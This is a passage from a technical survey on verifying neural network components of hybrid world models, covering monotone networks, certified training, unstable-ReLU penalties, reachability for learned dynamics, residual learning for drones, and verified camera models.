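Fingerhut and colleagues prove that interval propagation gives exactly the same bounds as the two evaluations on networks of this form. P and Q have no negative weights, so an interval's lower and upper ends don't mix until the final subtraction. In their tests, the two evaluations were 8 to 11 times faster than interval propagation, but some of that difference may be software overhead.

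### The limit set by total variation

No choice of P and Q can prove [0, 1] for the tent. The width of the bound is

[P(upper) − P(lower)] + [Q(upper) − Q(lower)],

the total rise of P plus the total rise of Q. As x goes from 0 to 2, the function climbs by 1, and P has to rise by at least that much. The function then falls by 1, and Q has to rise by at least that much. The width is therefore at least 2. The sum of all the climbs and falls is the function's *total variation*. With several inputs, Fingerhut and colleagues define it as the largest such sum along any sequence of points in which no input ever decreases, and prove that no bound of this form can be narrower.

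They also prove that some choice of P and Q reaches this limit. Let V(x) be the variation accumulated between the lower corner and x, and take

P = (V + N)/2 and Q = (V − N)/2.

For the tent, V(x) = x, and these formulas give min(x, 1) and ReLU(x − 1), so this method can't give a narrower bound than [−1, 1]. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (2018) uses an older version of this result, the Jordan decomposition, for functions of one input.

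A function that goes up and down many times has a large total variation even if its range is small, so the method suits functions with few turning points in each box. Splitting a box can also tighten the bounds. With P(x) = min(x, 1), splitting the tent's inputs at x = 1 gives exactly [0, 1] on both halves, whereas with the original formula the bounds on the second half stayed loose.

A simpler way to split a function whose slope never exceeds L is to add and subtract Lx. Both parts of N(x) = (N(x) + Lx) − Lx are then monotone. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (2021) searches for the best linear term. For the tent, L = 1 gives the bound [−2, 2], no tighter than interval propagation. Fingerhut and colleagues built networks this way from Lipschitz-bounded layers. With two inputs, the range they proved was 19 times as wide as the range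 seen in samples, compared with 1.05 times for networks with non-negative weights.

The total-variation limit applies only to differences of monotone functions. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) considers a more general way of separating increasing from decreasing effects. It shows that every system with limited slopes has a tightest such separation, but evaluating it means solving a minimization problem over the box, which is the problem the verifier started with. General ReLU networks aren't subject to the limit either. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* cites a proof that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it and has interval bounds as close to exact as one likes. Nobody has a practical way to train such networks, whereas P and Q can be trained by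 gradient descent.

### Accuracy and tightness in tests

Fingerhut and colleagues tested their networks on small regression tasks: a curve built from two sine waves with six turning points, a pendulum, and a pair of connected water tanks. They measured accuracy with R², the share of variation in the test data that a network explains (1 means perfect predictions). Their networks' mean R² was at most 0.011 below that of an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters.

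On the sine curve with four layers, R² fell from 0.9998 for the ordinary network to 0.9895 for the monotone difference, so the unexplained variation rose about fiftyfold and the typical error about sevenfold. On the tanks with eight layers, R² barely changed, from 0.9985 to 0.9984.

The next table shows the width of each method's proved range divided by the width of the range seen in samples, so 1 is exact. All four methods bounded the same networks, trained on the sine curve, and each input range extended 0.05 on either side of a point. CROWN is linear relaxation with fixed slopes, and alpha-CROWN tunes the slopes.

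| Layers | Two evaluations | Zonotopes | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The two evaluations give poor bounds on shallow networks and good ones on deep networks, while the bounds from zonotopes and CROWN get looser with every layer. In a separate test, where zonotopes bounded an ordinary network, the two evaluations did even worse at two layers, with 5.92 against 1.08 for zonotopes. The test also somewhat favours the two evaluations, because the curve has only six turning points over an input width of 6. Only about one input range in ten contains a turning point, and on the rest the total variation equals the true width of the output range.

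Alpha-CROWN gave the tightest bounds at every depth, but at eight layers it took 4.3 seconds per range, while the two evaluations took 0.0002 seconds, about 20,600 times less. A verifier could use the time saved to split the input region into about 20,600 pieces. With one input, that would make the bound almost exact, but with six inputs it allows only about five pieces per input.

The monotone difference kept its advantage over zonotopes as the number of inputs grew. With 20 inputs and input ranges extending 0.5 on either side, the ratio was 1.07 for the monotone difference and 1.77 for zonotopes on an ordinary network. With 100 inputs, the ratios were 1.17 and 360, but the ordinary networks fitted the data poorly, and Fingerhut and colleagues exclude such cases from comparisons. Only two of the inputs affected the output nonlinearly, so these tests provide little evidence about functions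 with many interacting inputs.

These networks are also sensitive to their initial weights. Non-negative weights can't cancel each other, so the values inside the network grow easily. When Fingerhut and colleagues made the initial weights about 3.6 times larger, the network failed to fit the sine curve. Replacing negative weights with zero during training left a third of them stuck at zero and cut R² from 0.98 to 0.76. Fingerhut and colleagues therefore let the weights take any sign and used their absolute values.

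### Penalizing the width during training

Because the width of the bound comes from two evaluations, it is cheap to include in the training loss:

loss = squared prediction error + β × width of the proved range around a training point.

Ordinary networks can have such penalties too, but computing the width then means propagating a set through the network at every training step. The tanks, with three layers, show what the penalty does:

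| β | R² | Proved width ÷ sampled width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.9985 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.9852 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.8646 | 1.00 |

Without a penalty, P and Q can both rise where their rises cancel, which widens the bound without changing the network's output. A small penalty removes these canceling rises with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the bound is exact, it can narrow further only if the network's output varies less, so a larger penalty just makes the predictions worse.

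The tanks are an easy case because their next state is itself monotone, so Q isn't needed. A fuller tank drains faster, so as its level rises, the next level rises but the *change* in level falls. With eight layers and the method unchanged, the ratio was 1.08 for networks that predicted the next state and 1.37 for networks that predicted the change.

Fingerhut and colleagues also applied the tank network repeatedly, starting each step from the box proved at the previous step. The proved range stayed close to the sampled range, which shrank more than ten-thousandfold. Zonotopes pushed through an ordinary eight-layer network exceeded a median size of a million after eleven steps, but with three layers they stayed within a factor of 7 of the sampled range. This was the only multi-step test. It used a monotone system with a constant inflow and left out model error.

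### Which systems are monotone

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) lists traffic networks, queues, some chemical reactions and some populations among naturally monotone systems. Engineers can also design controllers that make a system monotone, as they do for some power grids.

For such a system, one evaluation can prove that it stays safe forever. Suppose f predicts the next state, with any disturbances at their highest values, and some state c satisfies f(c) + e ≤ c in every variable. Any state below c then leads to another state below c, so the set of states below c is an invariant. For a road network, c might list a traffic density for each section, all below the level at which the road jams.

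Alavi and colleagues search for more flexible invariants by training a monotone network as a barrier certificate. Their method requires that any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, which is true of overcrowded roads and drug overdoses. They certified a freeway model with 1,000 sections in 542 seconds and a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds. On these problems, two competing methods either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory. The method only needs to query a simulator at chosen points, so a large neural world model could serve as the simulator if it were monotone by construction.

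A monotone component doesn't make a whole hybrid model monotone, however. The drone's lift falls as its height rises, so a higher starting point leads to a lower upward speed, while a higher speed leads to a greater height. Reversing the sign of the height doesn't help, because a higher speed would then lower the reversed height. The drone's states rotate like those of a spring, so boxes around them grow through the wrapping effect even when the bound on the network is exact at every step.

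## Training a network to be easy to verify

All the restrictions described so far rule out some functions before training starts. A designer can instead keep an ordinary ReLU network and change only the training. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, and a verifier can bound some of the resulting networks much more tightly than others. For the tent-shaped function, interval propagation gave [−2, 2] with one formula and [−1, 1] with another. If the training loss includes the proved bounds, gradient descent moves towards weights that give tighter bounds, as the second formula does.

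### A loss built from proved bounds

Most work on *certified training* concerns image classifiers. The basic method has four steps:

1. Take a training image and the box of all images that differ from it by at most ε in each pixel.
2. Push the box through the network with interval propagation. This gives a lower limit on how far the right label's score leads each other label's score.
3. Compute the usual loss as if every lead were at its lower limit. No image in the box can have a higher loss.
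4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss. Interval propagation consists of sums, products and maxima, so a program can differentiate through it as it does through the network.

With two labels, the usual loss when the right label leads by m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose the right label leads by 1.5 on the original image and by 0.9 on the worst image that an attack finds in the box, and the proved lower limit on its lead anywhere in the box is −0.5. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the original image, which is 0.20. *Adversarial training* reduces the loss on the attack's image, 0.34, and certified training reduces the loss at the proved limit, 0.97. The true worst loss in the box lies between 0.34 and 0.97.

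In a randomly initialized network, the bounds are so wide that step 4 gives little useful guidance. The first version of the method therefore started with a tiny box and enlarged it over hundreds of passes through the data.

Newer methods mix the second and third losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

(1 − α) × loss on the attacked image + α × loss from the interval bounds,

often with α of a few hundredths or less. Another, SABR, runs interval propagation only on a small box around the attacked image. The mixed loss is no longer an upper limit on the true worst loss, but that doesn't make the final proof unsound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Branch and bound can also remove much of the looseness that interval propagation leaves, so training doesn't have to remove all of it.

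### Accuracy and verification time on images

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, add a teacher network, which they train adversarially. They then train a second network of the same design to match the teacher's outputs on attacked images while also reducing the interval loss. The table compares this method, AD-CERT, with adversarial training and with the interval loss alone. "Certified" means certified accuracy, as for the Lipschitz-bounded classifiers, but here a verifier supplies the proofs. All the networks are convolutional and have seven layers.

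| Images, largest change per pixel | Adversarial: correct | Interval loss: correct | Interval loss: certified | AD-CERT: correct | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 67.5% | 56.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 26.8% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

AD-CERT trains networks that are easier to verify than adversarially trained ones, but their ordinary accuracy is 7 to 20 percentage points lower. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a verifier on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for changes of 2/255, allowing up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images for an adversarially trained teacher and 64.4% for its AD-CERT student. On Tiny-ImageNet, it certified 17.4% for the teacher and 32.6% for the student.

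AD-CERT loses nearly all its advantage over the plain interval loss at a perturbation size of 8/255. SortNet, a Lipschitz-bounded sorting network, certifies 40.4% of the images at that size, more than any ReLU network in the comparison. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations for perturbations this large. So restricting the architecture can still work better than training an unrestricted one when input ranges are large.

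Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that careful tuning makes the older methods much more competitive than earlier papers suggested, and that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Published figures are probably somewhat too high, because it is common to tune on the test images. When they tuned on separate images instead, the trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy was worse in every case.

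The proofs still take a lot of computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They recommend designing training methods that make networks faster to verify instead of using ever longer time limits.

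### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Replacing interval propagation with linear relaxation in step 2 consistently gives worse networks in practice, even though it should bring the loss closer to the true worst case. Jovanović and colleagues, cited by Melis and colleagues, attribute this *paradox of certified training* to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimize.

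A proved bound can jump even with a single ReLU. Let f(x) = x − ReLU(x), which is never above zero, and let x range over [−1, u]. Replacing ReLU(x) with a lower bound αx gives f the upper bound (1 − α)u. A common rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than the distance from zero to the lower end of the range, which is 1 here, and to 0 otherwise. The upper bound is therefore 0.99 at u = 0.99 and exactly 0 at u = 1.01. Inside a network, u depends on the weights of earlier layers, so a tiny change in those weights can make the loss jump, and the gradient does not reflect the jump. Interval propagation gives the upper bound u on both sides of u = 1, which is looser above 1 but changes smoothly.

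Training with intervals also makes the interval bounds much tighter on the finished network than on an ordinary one. Training with relaxations tighter than intervals doesn't have this effect.

The mixed losses avoid the problem by getting their accuracy from the attack and using intervals only for the proved part. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose at first, but certified accuracy then collapsed. Other researchers smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which turns a jump like the one at u = 1 into a slope. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, so solving the optimization problem could be worthwhile.

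### Which functions can have exact bounds

Some theorems show that for certain functions no network has exact interval bounds, so even perfect training can't find one. Others show that networks with almost exact bounds always exist. The function |x| on [−1, 1] is an example of how both can be true.

The obvious network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−t, t], interval propagation bounds each term by t and their sum by 2t, twice the true maximum. A larger network can do better by dividing the height of the graph into N layers:

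|x| = (1/N) × the sum of min(uₖ, 1) for k = 1 to N, where
uₖ = N·ReLU(x − (k − 1)/N) + N·ReLU(−x − (k − 1)/N).

Each term measures how much of layer k lies below the graph. Since min(u, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − u), the network needs 3N ReLUs. Interval propagation still counts both arms of the graph, but the limit of 1 removes the double counting in every full layer. Only one layer can be partly full on both sides, so the bound is off by at most 1/(2N). With 30 ReLUs, the network computes |x| exactly and its interval bounds are within 0.05 of the true range.

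No ReLU network that computes |x| can reduce the excess to zero on every interval. An interval bound on a sum is exact only if every term reaches its own limit at the same input. On [−t, t], |x| reaches its maximum at both ends. If the bound were exact on a short enough interval, some unit would therefore have to be at the same limit at both ends, as would some unit that feeds it, and so on back to the input. This is impossible because the input is −t at one end and t at the other.

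The theorems don't conflict because how short the interval has to be depends on the network. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies three points, there is a true robustness property around those points that interval propagation can't prove. That property can depend on the network. In the universal approximation result, we set a tolerance first and then build a network whose interval bounds are within that tolerance of the function's true range.

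*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader et al., 2024) proves that max(a, b) poses an obstacle for the triangle relaxation, but only in networks that compute the function exactly. Replacing x and −x with a and b in the layered formula gives a network that approximates it. For a and b in [0, 1], this network's output is within 1/(2N) of max(a, b), and even its interval bounds are exact, because the network is monotone.

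A learned component of a world model has some model error anyway, so these impossibility theorems don't rule out a useful one, but it may have to be much larger. The layered network needs 30 ReLUs to approximate max(a, b) to within 0.05, while an ordinary network computes it exactly with one ReLU.

### Penalizing unstable ReLUs

A designer can also add a training penalty on unstable ReLUs, because they are the main thing that slows branch and bound. Suppose an unstable unit's input ranges over [−0.2, 3]. Raising its bias by 0.2 makes the input non-negative everywhere, so the verifier can replace the ReLU with its input. The next layer can often compensate for the change. If training stabilized every ReLU this way, the network would be affine, so the penalty has to stay mild.

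In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) tested such penalties on networks that predict a number, which is closer to world modelling than classifying images is. The networks learned three curved functions of two variables and had two, three or five hidden layers of 25 units. A mixed-integer solver then searched for each network's lowest output. The table shows the mean squared error on test data relative to that of a network trained without a penalty, averaged over the three functions.

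| Penalty | Strength | 2 layers | 3 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of each unit's input range | 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Width of each unit's input range | 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
| Width of each unit's input range | 0.01 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 11.04 |
| Unstable ReLUs | 0.0001 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Unstable ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1.34 |
| Unstable ReLUs | 0.01 | 2.28 | 3.11 | 6.47 |

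A mild penalty improved the predictions, perhaps because it prevented overfitting. At a strength of 0.001, the width penalty cut unstable ReLUs in the three-layer networks from 75 to between 32 and 43 on the two simpler functions, and most solver runs for those networks finished in under a second. Without a penalty, the solver did not finish within 1,800 seconds on the five-layer networks. Training took about 1.4 to 3 times as long with either penalty.

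Tsay also directly penalized the gap between the network's output and its triangle relaxation. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap at the training points, but it left about as many unstable ReLUs, so the solver still had to split many cases. It also made training 5 to 10 times slower. Combining this penalty with the width penalty worked best at low strengths.

Another kind of penalty applies to units that switch on or off between an input and an attacked copy of it. It needs no bound propagation, but it only makes units consistent at the points tried in training, so a verifier still has to check the rest of the region.

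### Training until the loss is a proof

The loss of a certified classifier covers boxes around the training images, so it gives no guarantee for new images. When a system has few state variables, the training sets can cover every state that matters, which allows a stronger guarantee. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do this for barrier certificates, using zonotopes instead of intervals. Their loss sums the amounts by which the proved bounds violate the three conditions on a certificate. The condition on states where the certificate equals zero is the hardest to check, because that set of states moves whenever the weights change. At each training step, the program splits the state space, discards every piece on which the certificate provably isn't zero, and encloses what remains in zonotopes. A loss of zero proves that the certificate meets all three conditions, so the usual cycle of training,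 verifying and retraining is unnecessary.

### Training learned dynamics for tight reachable sets

The same idea applies to a network that predicts the next state. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, train such networks with

loss = prediction error + λ·log(1 + total width),

where the total width adds up the proved ranges of every state variable at every step. The logarithm keeps the enormous ranges of an untrained network from dominating. Training starts with predictions one step ahead and lengthens them gradually, while the set of starting states shrinks to its final size. Between steps, the program describes the states by linear functions of shared symbols plus an interval for the rest, which avoids much of the wrapping effect.

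They tested this on a robot pushing a T-shaped object, with a network of three 96-unit layers, and on a quadrotor, with a network of two 64-unit layers. Prediction got slightly worse, and the proved sets became much smaller. For the quadrotor's planning model, the proved volume was 1.32 times the volume dense sampling found over the basic horizon, and 1.89 times over a horizon five times as long. That model is an easy case because it predicts only the drone's position from its last position and a velocity command, and this function should be close to linear.

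The drone's full equations of motion with a trained neural controller were harder. Over the longest horizon, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42% of trajectories for which the program returned an infinite volume. Splitting the starting angles into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite volumes to 24%.

The bounds can be computed fast enough to use while a robot is moving. On a real robot arm, the planner computed new plans and their proved sets about ten times a second. Under large disturbances in simulation, planning with these sets and the specially trained models succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinary models, especially for the quadrotor.

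### Lengthening the proof one step at a time

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains the controller instead. The dynamics model is a fixed ReLU network, and the goal is to prove that the controller keeps the system safe for as many steps as possible. Training first aims at safety after one step, then after two, and so on. At each stage, training divides the starting states into cells and penalizes every cell whose proved range overlaps an unsafe region. If an obstacle occupies positions 0.4 to 0.6 and the proved range is [0.1, 0.45], the penalty is (0.45 − 0.4) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.025, and it is zero once the upper limit drops below 0.4. Cells that came close to failing at earlier steps stay in the training set, so that a later stage doesn't undo an earlier proof.

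The next table compares this method with the best of six others by the number of steps for which the verifier proved safety from every starting state. The reward measures how well the controller does its task.

| System | State variables | Dynamics network | Steps proved | Best other method | Reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8, 8 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
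| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 10, 10 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Flat quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6, 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Flat quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 6, 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Full quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 16, 16 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

Only lane following lost much reward. The quadrotors' time steps are 0.02 seconds long, so the proofs cover one second of two-dimensional flight and 0.3 seconds of three-dimensional flight. In tests from ten million sampled starting states, the trained controllers stayed safe for all 500 steps of each run, but these tests don't prove that the controllers are safe from every starting state.

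Part of the gain came from using several controllers. When one couldn't be made safe from every starting cell, Wu and colleagues trained further copies for the cells that failed. A single controller covered 74.7% of the full quadrotor's starting states. The rest of the gain came from bounding several steps at a time and starting each block from the box computed for the previous one. For the full quadrotor at eight steps, this cut the time for 20 passes of training from 404 seconds to 50.

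These dynamics networks have 12 to 32 ReLUs each, so the method combined shaped training with a very small architecture. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shen and Chou include model error in their proofs, though Shen and Chou suggest adding a margin estimated from data.

### How far the image results carry over

The accuracy that classifiers lose is a poor guide to what a small physical component would lose. A classifier trained for perturbations of up to 8/255 has to give the same label to every input in a box, even where the right label may be hard to determine, whereas a model of ground effect only has to vary as slowly as the real force does. Tsay found that mild penalties did not reduce accuracy, and those results are a better guide, although they are for problems with two inputs and report average errors, not the largest ones.

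Suppose Tsay's results carried over to the large network from the twenty-step comparison, which had a model error e of 0.005 and an extra width k of 0.6. In the deepest networks, a strength of 0.001 raised squared error by 75%, which makes the typical error about a third larger, so e would rise to 0.0066. If training also cut k to 0.2, the proved range after twenty steps would be 1.4 wide, compared with 399 before and 6.4 for the restricted network. The improvement depends almost entirely on k, and nobody has measured both k and the worst-case model error before and after training.

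The image results are more relevant to a network that predicts camera frames. Training such a network can cover only small neighbourhoods of the frames in the data, which is the setting where accuracy dropped by 7 to 20 points.

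## Dividing the work between written equations and the network

The designer of a hybrid world model decides what the network has to learn before choosing an architecture or a training method. If written equations predict most of the motion, the network only has to supply the remainder, and a small or tightly restricted one may be accurate enough. The written part of the model can also handle jumps, such as a foot hitting the floor, with ordinary branches. If the network has fewer inputs, a verifier can cover its input space with fewer pieces.

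### Learning only what the equations miss

Suppose the drone's thrust ranges from 0 to 15 newtons, and a verifier's bounds are always too wide by 10% of the network's output range. If the network predicts the total force on the drone, the bounds are about 1.5 newtons too wide, three times the landing's margin. If it predicts only the ground effect, which ranges from 0 to 1 newton, the bounds are 0.1 newtons too wide. A written equation then supplies the thrust, and the verifier can handle that equation exactly. Roboticists call this approach *residual* learning.

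Shi and colleagues divided the work this way for a real drone. A pilot flew it for about six minutes, and they calculated the missing force at each moment from the measured acceleration, the weight and the expected thrust. Their network has four hidden layers. It takes 12 numbers describing the drone's height, velocity, tilt and motor commands, and predicts the three components of the missing force. Spectral normalization limits the network's Lipschitz constant.

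The controller needs that limit because it chooses motor speeds to cancel a predicted force that itself depends on the motor speeds. It therefore uses the prediction for its previous command to choose the next one. Suppose the thrust T should satisfy T = 10 − F(T). If F changes by 0.5 newtons per newton of thrust, each repetition halves any error in T and the commands settle. If F changes by 1.5, the error grows by half each time and the commands never settle.

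The proof then limits the position error that remains after a long time to

e / (Λ·(K − L·ρ)).

Here e is the model error, L is the Lipschitz bound, and Λ and K are the controller's gains for errors in position and velocity. ρ limits how much the motor commands change between steps for a given tracking error. With e = 0.1, Λ = 1, K = 2 and L·ρ = 0.5, the limit is 6.7 centimetres. Tripling L raises it to 20 centimetres, and the proof fails once L·ρ reaches K. L can be calculated from the network's weights, but the proof assumes limits on ρ and e.

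In flight tests, a controller without the network struggled to land because the ground effect held the drone about 13 centimetres above the floor. With the network, the height error fell to zero and sideways drift fell by as much as 90%. A purely linear model reduced the height error but still couldn't land the drone. Without spectral normalization, the controller sometimes produced commands that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues planned to test disturbances outside the training data, such as wind from an array of fans.

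A designer can also improve the written equations. The classical formula for a rotor of diameter D at height z above the floor multiplies the thrust by 1/(1 − (D/8z)²), which adds 1.6% at a height of D and 33% at D/4. The network matched the forces measured in hovering flight much better than this formula did, but a program could keep the formula and train the network on its remaining error. The formula would then supply most of the steep rise in thrust near the floor, so the network could have a smaller Lipschitz bound.

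### Giving the network fewer inputs

Cutting each input into ten pieces gives a trillion boxes for 12 inputs but only a thousand for three. Physics often shows which inputs are unnecessary. Over a flat floor, the ground effect doesn't depend on the drone's horizontal position, so Shi and colleagues left that position out of the network's inputs. When they flew the drone along an ellipse that was partly over a table, they had to add the two horizontal coordinates and train a new network. The height error in that test was 15.3 centimetres without the network and 2.7 with it.

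A program that knows where the table is could instead compute the height above whatever surface is below and pass that to the original network. The network's prediction would be briefly wrong while only some of the rotors are over the table, and that error would count as model error.

Leaving out an input that matters also adds to the model error. If tilting the drone changes the force by up to 0.1 newtons either way and the tilt isn't an input to the network, the model error rises by up to 0.1 newtons. That is a fifth of the landing's margin, but leaving out the tilt also cuts the number of boxes by a factor of ten.

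### Putting jumps into the program

Networks fit sudden changes badly. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured this by simulating a 10-centimetre cube tumbling onto floors of different stiffness. The cube sank 40 millimetres into the softest floor and 12 into the hardest, so even the hardest was much softer than a real floor. They trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity and then ran them for a third of a second. Networks trained on 5,000 throws onto the hardest floor did worse than networks trained on 50 throws onto the softest.

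Some of this error is unavoidable, because a tiny change in how a cube lands can decide which way it falls. But the simulator, started from the same noisy measurements, had errors at most a tenth as large as the networks'. Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to deep learning's tendency to choose the smoothest function that fits the data. Spectral normalization strengthens that tendency, so it makes contact harder to learn even though it helps with the ground effect.

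A branch in the program avoids the problem. For example, a ball might fall at a constant 2 m/s and stop when it hits the floor. After a time step of 0.1 seconds, a ball that started more than 0.2 metres up is still falling, and a lower one has stopped. The speed at the end of the step therefore jumps by 2 m/s at a starting height of 0.2 metres. As with the force on the drone's leg, any continuous network must be wrong by at least 1 m/s beside the jump, but an "if" statement that checks the height gives the exact speed.

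The branch has to be in the right place, though. Suppose the real floor is a centimetre higher than the program assumes. For heights between 0.20 and 0.21 metres, the program is wrong by the full 2 m/s. A residual network would have to output 2 inside that range and 0 outside it, which means fitting two jumps instead of one, and its error would again reach at least 1 m/s. Parmar and colleagues raise this objection to residual learning in general.

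A safer design treats the floor's height as uncertain in the program, say by a centimetre either way. The verifier then has to allow both outcomes for heights between 0.19 and 0.21 metres, and the model is exact everywhere else. The drawback is that a set of states straddling the floor splits into two sets, which the verifier has to follow separately.

A network can also learn where the jump is. In ContactNets, an earlier method by Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, networks describe the shapes of the objects and the friction between them, and a physics simulator computes the contact from these. The distance between two objects is a continuous function of their positions, so a network with a Lipschitz bound can represent it well. A small error in that distance moves the contact only slightly. Parmar and colleagues caution that the method needs a lot of knowledge about the system and covers only dry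 friction and impacts without bounce.

### Learned models of a camera

Nobody can write an equation for what a camera will show. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a network to draw the view from the wing of an aircraft as it taxis along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led Reluplex.) They used a *generative adversarial network*, in which a generator learns to draw images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two random numbers, called *latents*, that stand for whatever these don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

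Most verifiers at the time accepted only plain ReLU layers, so Katz and colleagues trained a second generator, with four layers of 256 units, to copy the first. Joined to the controller, it forms one network that takes four numbers and outputs a steering command. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states and gets close to the centre within 16 seconds.

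The guarantee covers only images that the generator can draw. When Katz and colleagues trained the small generator directly, it drew only views between the dashes. A proof based on it would have been easier but less useful, because it would have covered fewer images. To detect this kind of failure, they used a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce.

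### A camera model with no random input

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latents. They argue that latents have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to cover a wide range of them, including values that give images no camera would produce. A later version of the paper added tests and faster verification.

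Their network draws a 96 × 96 grey image from two state variables. Three ordinary layers of 32, 64 and 432 units produce a coarse picture of 12 × 12 cells, and three further layers each double its height and width. The network has about 31,000 parameters. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the state has four variables, but a still image shows only the cart's position and the pole's angle. The two speeds are used only in the written equations of motion.

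Training combines two losses:

- The *reconstruction loss* is the squared difference between the drawn image and the real one. In the later version it gives more weight to pixels that influence the controller, which the program finds by blanking out one patch of the image at a time and recording how much the controller's action changes.
- The *control loss* is the squared difference between the controller's action on the drawn image and on the real one.

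The control loss matters because two images can look alike and still make the controller act differently. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, adding this loss cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, and the gap between simulated and real runs from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. Giving the loss too much weight makes the images much worse while the runs stay accurate, because the network then fits one controller instead of the camera, and a different controller would need a new camera model.

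For the proof, the first version describes sets of states and images as *star sets*. Like a zonotope, a star set is a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, but the multipliers can obey any linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely over [−1, 1]. Each time step has four parts:

1. Push the set of states through the camera model. Star sets pass through the linear parts exactly, and a slightly larger set covers each unstable ReLU.
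2. Push the resulting set of images through the controller and solve two small optimization problems to get the smallest and largest action.
3. Give the range of each state variable and the range of actions to a separate program that bounds the equations of motion.
4. Put the new ranges into a star set and start again.

Step 3 treats states and actions as independent, so the verifier also considers a car that is close to an obstacle but brakes as if it were far away. Cai and colleagues avoided this loss of dependence by analysing the networks and the equations together. The later version switched to linear bound propagation, which took 0.8 seconds per starting box on CartPole instead of 894 but gave bounds about 30% wider.

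The table compares the model with a two-latent generator over 20 time steps. "Width" is the width of the proved range for the safety margin, so smaller values mean tighter bounds.

| System | Action error, latents | Action error, no latents | Width, latents | Width, no latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.963 | 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 | 0.018 | 0.322 | 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.533 | 0.793 |
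| Car braking | 0.123 | 0.025 | 1.832 | 0.477 |

*New preprint*, the University of Florida lab's announcement of the first version, called the deterministic model "a tiny bit less picture-perfect". In the later tests, the deterministic model's images were closer to the real ones than the other generator's on all four systems. However, the two generators were also trained with different losses, so latents may not explain the whole gap.

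### A statistical bound on the model error

The proof concerns the drawn images, and Geng and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to connect it to the real system. They run the real system and the model from the same randomly chosen starting states, and score each pair of runs by the largest distance between the real and modelled states at any step. With 99 pairs, the bound is the 95th smallest score, and the score of a new pair from the same distribution exceeds it with a probability of at most 5%. The verifier then widens every proved set by this bound.

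On CartPole the bound was 0.093 for the model without latents and 1.472 for the generator with them. The table of results for the first version shows what adding the bound does to *recall*, the share of the starting cells that really are safe which the method also certifies:

| System | Recall without the error bound | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Pendulum | 0.93 | 0.65 |
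| MountainCar | 0.96 | 0.94 |

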